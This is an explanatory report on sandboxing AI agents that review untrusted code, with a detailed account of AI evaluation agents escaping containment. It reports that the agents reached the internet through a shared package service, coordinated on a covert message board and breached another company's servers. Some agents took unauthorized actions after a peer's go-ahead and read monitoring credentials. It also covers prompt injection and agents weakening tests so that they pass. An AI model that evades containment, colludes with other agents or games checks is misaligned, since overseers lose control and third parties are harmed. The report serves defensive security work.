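| Fetch | An address and exact version chosen by the developer | Downloads from the code host and listed package registries | None for public code; a broker adds a read-only key for private packages | Until the download ends | Read-only archive and its hash | Installation code can't use this connection, because nothing from the archive runs here |
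| Read | The archive and any earlier test records | None from the sandbox; the harness contacts the model | None in the sandbox | One review | Findings in a fixed format, and proposed tests | A hijacked agent can mislead the developer but can't run commands |
| Run | The archive and one proposed test | None | None | One test, with a time limit | A short record of the result | Hostile code finds no keys to steal and can't contact other systems |
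| Report | Findings and test records, treated as data | The developer's issue tracker only | A short-lived token that can create one report | Until delivery | One report of limited length | A hijacked agent can't publish software, merge code or flood the tracker |

This arrangement lacks connections that several of the earlier incidents depended on. CodeRabbit's analyzer could reach the service's secrets, but an analyzer in the run stage would have access to none. The malware scanner that Mythos 5's package compromised would have had no credentials to leak if a separate program had stored its results. The research model couldn't have scanned strangers' machines from a stage with no network.

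Keeping secrets away from an agent can make ordinary work harder. GitHub found that its coding agents still needed the compilers, scripts and settings on the host. It gives each agent a read-only view of the host's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. This saves a lot of setup in the agent's container, but a secret in a folder that nobody thought to cover would stay readable. Starting the run stage on an empty machine takes more preparation but is safer against such oversights.

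### Why the next stage shouldn't trust the findings

The findings come from an agent that has just read text written by a stranger. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, advises developers in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* to treat one agent's output as untrusted input when they pass it to another. For instance, a finding may quote a line of the repository, and an instruction in that line could hijack the next model that reads it. OWASP also advises against passing along an agent's complete conversation history, since it contains everything the agent read.

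A fixed format limits what an attacker can insert into a report. The report stage can require the severity to be "low", "medium" or "high" and accept only file names that exist in the archive. An explanation in ordinary prose is harder to check, so the stage can remove links, images and invisible characters, show the rest to the developer as plain text, and withhold it from later models.

GitHub applies checks of this kind after the agent has exited. Its software compares the changes the agent requested with a permitted list, limits their number (to three pull requests in a run, for example), and removes secrets and unwanted content. According to GitHub, even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify the repository. But GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that some configurations merge pull requests automatically, so the agent may still be able to modify it indirectly. A company that wants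 a person to review each change has to make sure its settings require it.

Format checks cannot catch a false statement in the correct format. If a comment in the code leads the agent to report no problems, the clean report will pass every test in the table. The developer's pipeline should therefore let a finding stop or delay an action, but never treat a clean report as permission to publish.

Trust in another program's output can also build up gradually. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives a hypothetical example. A company's other agents come to rely on an agent that approves purchases. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to that agent and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The company's logs look normal because a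 trusted agent carried out every step.

### What Mandiant and official bodies recommend

Czarniak's article, published in July 2026, advises companies to treat even their own code as untrusted input, since an outside package or a comment may contain hidden instructions. An agent that reports a flaw should also supply a test that reproduces it. The pipeline runs the test automatically in an isolated, monitored sandbox and discards the finding if the test doesn't reproduce the flaw. An engineer then reviews only the reproduced findings. Czarniak also recommends limiting the time and number of attempts, because an agent could otherwise keep rewriting the same failed test and run up a large bill.

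Some agents also write fixes. Czarniak recommends giving such an agent a short-lived token that works only for the repository and branch under review, so that an attacker who hijacks the agent can't change the company's other code. The agent should propose changes only through pull requests. The pipeline then runs the project's usual tests and repeats the test that exposed the flaw, and an engineer reviews the change before it is merged.

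Repeating the original test is valuable because, as OWASP warns, agents sometimes get tests to pass by deleting them or weakening what they check. The company should keep the original test where the agent writing the fix can't edit it.

The advice to discard findings is riskier. Czarniak acknowledges that focusing too much on filtering can create a false sense of security, and that an agent may silently miss a novel flaw. A company could have an engineer check a random sample of the discarded findings to at least estimate how many were real flaws.

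Google owns Mandiant and sells several of the products and services mentioned in the article, including Model Armor, which filters prompts, Wiz, which maps a company's cloud systems, and Mandiant's threat-modelling service. Still, a company could follow the main recommendations without buying anything from Google, and government agencies give much the same advice. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced the joint guidance on May 1, more than two months before Czarniak's article.

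| Subject | Czarniak | ASD's ACSC and partner agencies | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Unprivileged containers, and an isolated sandbox for tests | Separate high-risk agents, with no write access to logs | Containers, virtual machines or temporary cloud workspaces |
| Network | Monitor and restrict where data goes | Require human approval where an error would be costly, including for outgoing connections | Block outgoing access if the task doesn't need it |
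| Resource limits | Limit time and repeated attempts | Limit request rates and interrupt long tasks | Limit processor time, memory, disk space and processes |
| Credentials | Short-lived, for one repository and branch | Issued when needed for high-impact actions | Temporary and limited to the current task |
| Changes | Pull requests only | No high-impact action without human approval | Approval before an automated agent adds code |
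| Where to use agents | Mainly important code with a clear oracle | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | No automatic approval of commands on unfamiliar code |

The joint guidance also supports dividing the work into stages by recommending separate agents for separate functions, strict controls on what they pass to one another, and distinct roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. None of the three documents reports an experiment measuring how many attacks its recommendations would stop, so their agreement shows a consensus among practitioners more than proof that the recommendations work.

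Czarniak and the agencies differ most on where to use agents. Czarniak recommends them for some of a company's most important code, while the agencies would restrict them to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Reviewing a copy of a login system in a sealed sandbox is much less dangerous than giving an agent access to the live system, so the two positions may be closer than they look. But the task is still sensitive, because the list of flaws the agent produces would be very useful to an attacker.

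Later advice from one of these agencies suggests they don't mean to rule out scanning. NCSC-NZ's *Frontier AI* (2026) says that organizations using AI to look for flaws should run it in a sandbox, preferably in a test environment, under an account with only the permissions it needs. It also warns that an outside AI service may receive the organization's source code. The UK's agency wants organizations to consider first whether AI is the best way to achieve their goals, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

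### Should anyone deploy such a scanner?

The AI Now Institute, which ran the Friendly Fire experiment, doesn't think sandboxes and human review make these agents safe enough. It recommends against giving untrusted data to any agent that can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. It gives the same advice for agents whose output feeds a pipeline that doesn't clean its input, or whose output informs decisions about security or safety. Taken literally, this would rule out even the read stage alone, because the developer is scanning the repository to make a security decision.

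Milanov and Khlaaf address this advice to organizations with safety-critical operations. They argue that developers can't fix the vulnerability to prompt injection within the model itself. Removing an agent's ability to run commands would reduce the danger, but would also make the agent much less useful.

They don't think human approval solves the problem either. If a person has to approve each action, the company loses most of the benefit of automation. People also tend to accept what a machine suggests, and some companies give these tools to staff who have no security training and wouldn't recognize an attack. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) likewise lists as one of its ten main risks polished explanations that persuade people to approve harmful actions.

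The evidence on approval fatigue supports AI Now's objection, but the four-stage design doesn't rely on anyone to notice a dangerous command and stop it during the scan. The run stage treats all the code as hostile, and the developer reads the report after the microVM is gone. The objection still applies to the decision to install the repository, because a tired developer may believe an inaccurate report.

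The staged design is also built on AI Now's premise that an attacker may hijack the agent. The dispute is over whether the limits around the agent contain enough of the damage. The reading agent can still run arbitrary code, since it writes the tests, and AI Now could reasonably object to that. But those tests add little danger because the run stage already runs code from the same stranger. Friendly Fire didn't test whether a hostile program could do any harm from a machine with no network and no secrets.

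AI Now's condition about security decisions is harder for ordinary companies to accept. Without AI reviews, the developer would have to rely on conventional scanners and human reviewers, or do without the code. Conventional scanners process hostile files too, as CodeRabbit's did, and few companies have enough engineers to read every package they use.

A UK government pilot gives an idea of what a company would lose by following that condition. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine organizations used AI to examine the government's public code. One team passed each repository through six agents in turn, each challenging the previous agent's conclusions, and a person then checked the results. Another team ran conventional scanners first, then had models investigate the scanners' results. The teams produced 407 findings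 for £13,000 in model fees, about £32 each, not counting the participants' time. One finding was a critical flaw that could have let an outsider run code on a machine in an automated pipeline by posting a comment.

The teams' published methods involve reading the code but not running it, so the pilot is good evidence that a company can find serious flaws with only the fetch, read and report stages. The models also traced flaws across several connected services, and a crash test helps least with flaws of that kind. But the centre doesn't say how many of the agents' suggestions were false, and the teams already knew about some of the 407 and had other protections in place.

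Mozilla's experience suggests that running tests helps a lot in finding memory errors, but Mozilla also changed the models and credits both changes for the improvement. A fair test would give one model the same code with and without a way to run it. Neither Mozilla nor the UK centre reports having done that.

Both organizations were also examining their own code. Firefox's source code isn't written to deceive the scanner, so AI Now's warning about untrusted data may not apply to it. The strongest evidence for running code therefore comes from cases where running it is least dangerous. Code in a hostile repository could do nothing harmful during the test or print a false result, so the developer should give more weight to what the host can observe from outside the microVM, such as an attempt to open a network connection.

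The staged design still has risks. A flaw in the microVM could let hostile code reach the host, so the developer should use a host that holds nothing else of value. Somebody might also add a credential to the run stage because one test needs a private service, which would recombine what the stages were meant to separate. To catch such changes, the developer can regularly run a harmless program in that stage that looks for credentials and tries to contact an outside server. If the program finds a credential or reaches the server, the stage isn't safe to use.

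The review also protects only the machines it runs on. If the developer then installs the repository on a laptop that stores passwords, any hostile code that the scan missed will run there with the developer's permissions. A clean report therefore justifies continuing to use the code only in a sandbox.

For an ordinary library, the developer could start with the fetch and read stages, and use the run stage only when the agent suspects a flaw that a test can clearly confirm. An organization that runs a power grid has more reason to follow AI Now's advice, because the harm from a single missed attack could far outweigh what the scanner saves. It could still use an AI review to flag concerns about a package, but let engineers who have examined the code by other means decide whether to accept it.

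## Can a sandbox hold a model that is skilled at finding flaws?

The staged review works only if hostile code can't get past the isolation between stages. Most malicious packages don't try to, but a model trained to find software flaws might. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows what can happen.

OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model that it never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, also took part, but without the safeguards customers get. Both models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws. OpenAI runs such tests without its usual blocking classifiers to find out the most a model can do.

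### The intended isolation

OpenAI gave each run its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. In many runs, it intended the agent to have no internet access and no contact with other agents.

Many tasks need software packages, so OpenAI ran an internal package service, JFrog's Artifactory. When a container requested a package, the service fetched it from the public internet. The containers had no direct internet connection, but they could all contact a machine that had one.

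Many runs also shared a credential for the service. OpenAI meant it for downloading packages, but agents could use it to leave files that other agents would find. In Lampson's terms, the service was a storage channel between sandboxes that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

### Warnings from May to July

On May 12, an agent in a training run couldn't get a file that its task needed, so it left a note on the package service asking other agents for it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. The agents had turned the service into a message board without exploiting any flaw. By May 26, agents had also found a flaw that let them use the service to reach the internet.

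Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next security incident didn't know about the board or understand its importance.

On June 26, agents gained administrator rights on the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service both as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run, perhaps because a network scan seemed normal in a test of hacking skill.

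The agents' heavy use of the service made it crash on July 4. Responders investigated and found an unauthorized user account and other signs that somebody had taken control of the service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

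These repairs dealt with one flaw and one credential. The containers could still contact the service, and the service could still contact the internet, so any other flaw in the service could open the same route.

### From the restart to the discovery

Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service on July 8. They also found another way to leave messages on it, this time without a credential. The research model's training had overlapped with the weeks when the first message board was open, so anything it had learned from using the old messages remained after the rebuild erased them.

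METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between July 7 and 13.

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them on the board. Over the next three days, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

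Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users upload, and the agents used this to obtain production credentials. Important credentials were accessible from the machines that handled strangers' files, which is much the same weakness as in the malware scanner that leaked its keys to Claude Mythos 5.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A monitoring alert on July 19 led OpenAI to its agents' activity. On July 20, OpenAI found that the agents had obtained credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced because of the break-in. Agents had first reached the internet through the package service 54 days before the July 19 alert.

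### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

ExploitGym had warned that some tasks might be impossible, but some of the unsolved ones may only be very hard. An agent with a very hard task also works longer, which gives it more time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board when they did more reasoning, and it had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products do. Whether the tasks were impossible or only very hard, OpenAI had put persistent agents on tasks they couldn't finish and given them no good way to stop.

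Much of the cheating didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer by a shortcut, but they had read online that ExploitGym's scoring also checks whether a model used the intended flaw, so they kept attacking Hugging Face in search of a full solution. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check.

### Was the sandbox at fault?

The Stack, a technology news site, wrote in July that, based on OpenAI's disclosures so far, the design of the sandboxes "was not the problem". It described a July 1 talk in which OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj argued that microVMs confine agents better than containers or gVisor. According to The Stack, OpenAI had strengthened its sandboxes but paid too little attention to the package service they could reach.

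OpenAI's full report, published in August, shows that isolation failed too. On July 9, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. On July 19, agents broke out of one of the package service's containers and took control of the server it ran on. They used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw that OpenAI hadn't patched on that server.

The order of events still supports part of The Stack's claim. Agents reached the internet through the package service on July 8, before any of them controlled the machine around its sandbox. One of the agents that gained that control on July 9 then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network rules blocked it, and it got out only through the package service. A perfect container wouldn't have kept the agents off the internet while they could still use that service.

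Whether the sandbox was at fault depends on what "sandbox" means. OpenAI had deliberately connected it to a service with internet access, so if the term includes what the code may contact, the design was a large part of the problem. If it means only the barrier between the agent's code and the host, that barrier had weaknesses, but the agents didn't need to exploit them to reach Hugging Face.

Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that this connection was unnecessary. A person or another agent could fetch the packages and put them in a read-only location, much as the fetch stage does in the repository review. That would be slower for a lab running thousands of different tasks, but OpenAI later removed the package service from this research environment.

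Bhardwaj's talk also doesn't show that microVMs failed in the incident. OpenAI didn't make them mandatory for all workloads in this environment until July 20. They would have isolated the agents' containers more strongly, but the agents could still have reached the package service from inside.

### What OpenAI changed

The table separates the failures and gives OpenAI's response to each.

| Part | What failed | What OpenAI changed |
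|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Two agents took control of the virtual machine around their containers | High-risk or untrusted code must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine |
| Package service | Agents found unknown flaws in a service that had an internet connection | OpenAI removed this service from the environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing others |
| Network rules | The rules blocked direct connections but left an indirect route through the service | Two separate layers of rules, one at the sandbox and one across the wider group of servers |
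| Patching | A server still had a publicly known kernel flaw | Regular automated tests that look for flaws in software, services and settings |
| Human response | Staff saw warning signs but let the evaluations continue or restarted them | Clearer rules on who must respond, and tools that stop evaluations across the company |

Two layers of network rules help only if they don't share an exception. If both had allowed the package service to contact the internet, the agents could have gotten through both by that route. Restricting the services is therefore as important as adding the second layer.

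OpenAI also wants to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network limits. A firewall gives little protection if the program it confines can gain permission to reconfigure the network. On July 19, agents obtained cloud permissions that let them create new public entry points, which might have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

The slow response gave the agents more time even on the day OpenAI discovered them. The monitoring alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool, and took control of the server that the package service ran on.

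Under OpenAI's new rules, automated monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, responders then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. A pause within an hour of the July 19 alert would have come before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

This applies the fail-safe principle to people. On June 27, responders found an explanation for the alert and let the run continue. The test under the new rule is whether the alert was false, and that one wasn't. But the rule depends on somebody classifying the alert as severe. OpenAI is also working on a system that would automatically end an evaluation if nobody responds.

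Several of the new monitors read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents were often explicit about what they were doing. But OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve the system, so the incident is an unusually easy test of it.

OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. The evaluations during the incident did not have it. They also lacked the production prompts and reviewers that made such behaviour much rarer in later tests.

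The changes had not ended the problem by September. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, reports that OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model that month after catching an agent using DNS to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI had said in late August that some research workloads still needed upgrades, so this incident doesn't necessarily mean the finished design failed.

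### Anthropic's review of its own sandboxes

A review Anthropic published on August 31 found misconfigurations but no escapes from the company's own sandbox tooling. This finding is encouraging, but it covers only recent internal evaluations of pre-release models that ran inside that tooling.

It therefore doesn't cover the outside environment behind the July incidents, where Claude had an open internet connection and so no sandbox to break. It also relies on automated monitors to recognize an escape in a transcript. A model that never tried to escape would leave the same clean record as one that tried and failed, so the result is better evidence of how the models behaved than of how strong the sandbox is.

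Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation. It also asks pre-release models to break out of its virtualization software so it can fix any weakness they find.

Anthropic now asks outside organizations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow several practices:

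- Run the evaluation in a hardened sandbox that can contact only the model's own interface, and keep the key for that interface outside it.
- Check these limits before every evaluation.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State what the model may and may not do as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet".
- Monitor the run continuously, and end it if the model goes out of scope.

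Anthropic advises against writing "You do not have internet access" instead, because a misconfiguration can make that statement false, as happened in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. The instruction applies whether or not the connection is open.

Some evaluations need internet access, and for those Anthropic will work with the testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its declared scope.

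### How skilled are current models?

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or models practise attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

The AI Security Institute has since built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

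According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
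| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Without the error, the model would probably have been slower and might have failed some runs.

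The absence of defenders matters a great deal for containment. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a team that noticed the intrusion early and cut it off within an hour could have interrupted every run. OpenAI's experience shows that noticing an intrusion is the hard part.

Zero Energy tests attacks on a company network, not escapes from a sandbox. But OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox mainly by attacking a service on the surrounding network, which is closer to what the range tests. Even a strong sandbox may depend on servers, accounts and settings that a model like this could compromise.

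Failing the range isn't evidence that a model is safe to run with weak limits. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet agents using it had run code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data. They benefited from credentials and discoveries that other agents had shared.

Current models still fail on some targets. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on the challenges rated Easy, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% on those rated Hard, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

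OpenAI classes a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The AI Security Institute says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold. Anyone confining such a model should assume it might find a flaw in the sandbox that nobody else knows about.

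### Is sandboxing enough?

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, mainly evaluates other people's arguments on this question. Green criticizes OpenAI for ignoring what its team saw in May and for rebuilding the package service in July without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Both were failures to follow ordinary security practices, which better sandbox technology wouldn't have corrected.

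Green also raises a problem that even careful patching may not solve. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and that these changed what the recipients did. Green argues that personal agents exchanging text through email or shared documents would have the ingredients for a worm, a program that spreads from one system to the next. One agent would read a hostile message, follow it and pass it on.

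OpenAI's account supports the claim that such messages can change behaviour. One agent paused before running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, after recognizing that this was outside its task. Another agent then posted a go-ahead on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Other agents read the board but refused to take part.

Green reports that OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will pass on self-copying prompt injections, but hadn't seen one spread in the real world. The danger for personal agents is therefore a reasonable extrapolation from what happened inside OpenAI, but it hasn't materialized on that scale.

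A sandbox can prevent this kind of spread only where it controls the shared channel. For example, it might stop agents from writing to a package store. But an email assistant has to read and send messages, so its operator also needs the limits on combined permissions described earlier, such as requiring approval before the assistant writes to strangers.

Others doubt that ordinary virtual machines are strong enough even without a shared channel. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who found that GPT-5.6-Cyber could defeat one. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much code to contain a modern agent with cyber skills. Even a virtual display gives the agent more to attack. This is a good argument for a microVM with very few virtual devices, though an agent could still attack the code that remains.

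### Why the layers have to be independent

OpenAI recommends independent controls for each security goal, but these protect less when many agents work together. Suppose a sandbox has two independent layers, and each agent has a 1% chance of finding a way through each one (these numbers are invented). A single agent then has a 0.01% chance of getting through both.

Now suppose 1,200 agents try. If they can't communicate, the chance that at least one of them gets through both layers is:

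1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,200 ≈ 11%

If agents can share what they find, one can find a way through the first layer and another a way through the second. With 1,200 agents, at least one will almost certainly find a way through each layer. A message board can therefore cancel most of the benefit of a second layer.

The 11% figure is for independent attempts, but copies of one model may all try the same thing. Even so, keeping agents from communicating is a separate layer of security, and OpenAI's shared package service weakened it.

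Layers can also depend on each other in less obvious ways. The secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. If an attacker can use stolen credentials to turn off monitoring, one breach defeats two controls. Monitoring should therefore run under accounts that the monitored systems can't reach, and its logs should be stored where the agents can't change them.

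In the repository review, the microVM, a firewall outside it and a host without credentials are fairly independent layers, because a flaw in the virtualization software could let code escape the microVM but wouldn't add credentials to the host. The firewall is less independent if it runs on that host, since escaped code might be able to change its rules.

### Why testing has to continue

A sandbox can become less secure even if nobody changes its settings, because researchers may publish a flaw in its software and models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the Zero Energy network, but the next models tested broke in every time, so the first result would have been a poor guide to how long the network would stay secure.

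Anthropic recommends that testers use the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox before an evaluation begins. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise the test closely, and it should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

As with the prompt-injection test described earlier, a short test with no escapes is weak evidence that the sandbox will hold. If a model had a one-in-1,000 chance of escaping in each run, 100 test runs would probably include no escapes, but a 3,000-run evaluation would probably include at least one. Anthropic therefore suggests testing at length when an evaluation will involve hundreds or thousands of runs.

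Testing can also find faults unrelated to the sandbox's isolation. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using several models to search a test copy of its own research platform. It found and fixed several real problems, including a previously unknown cloud misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users, whose permissions might have made escaping the sandbox unnecessary.

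The AI Security Institute had its own reason to examine its systems closely, because its agents had acted against real people during a test. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work.

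Staff also need to practise the response. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, tells organizations to rehearse emergency shutdowns and to use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. A rehearsal could measure how long staff take to stop every agent after an alert. On July 19, OpenAI took more than five hours after an alert to begin stopping its agents.
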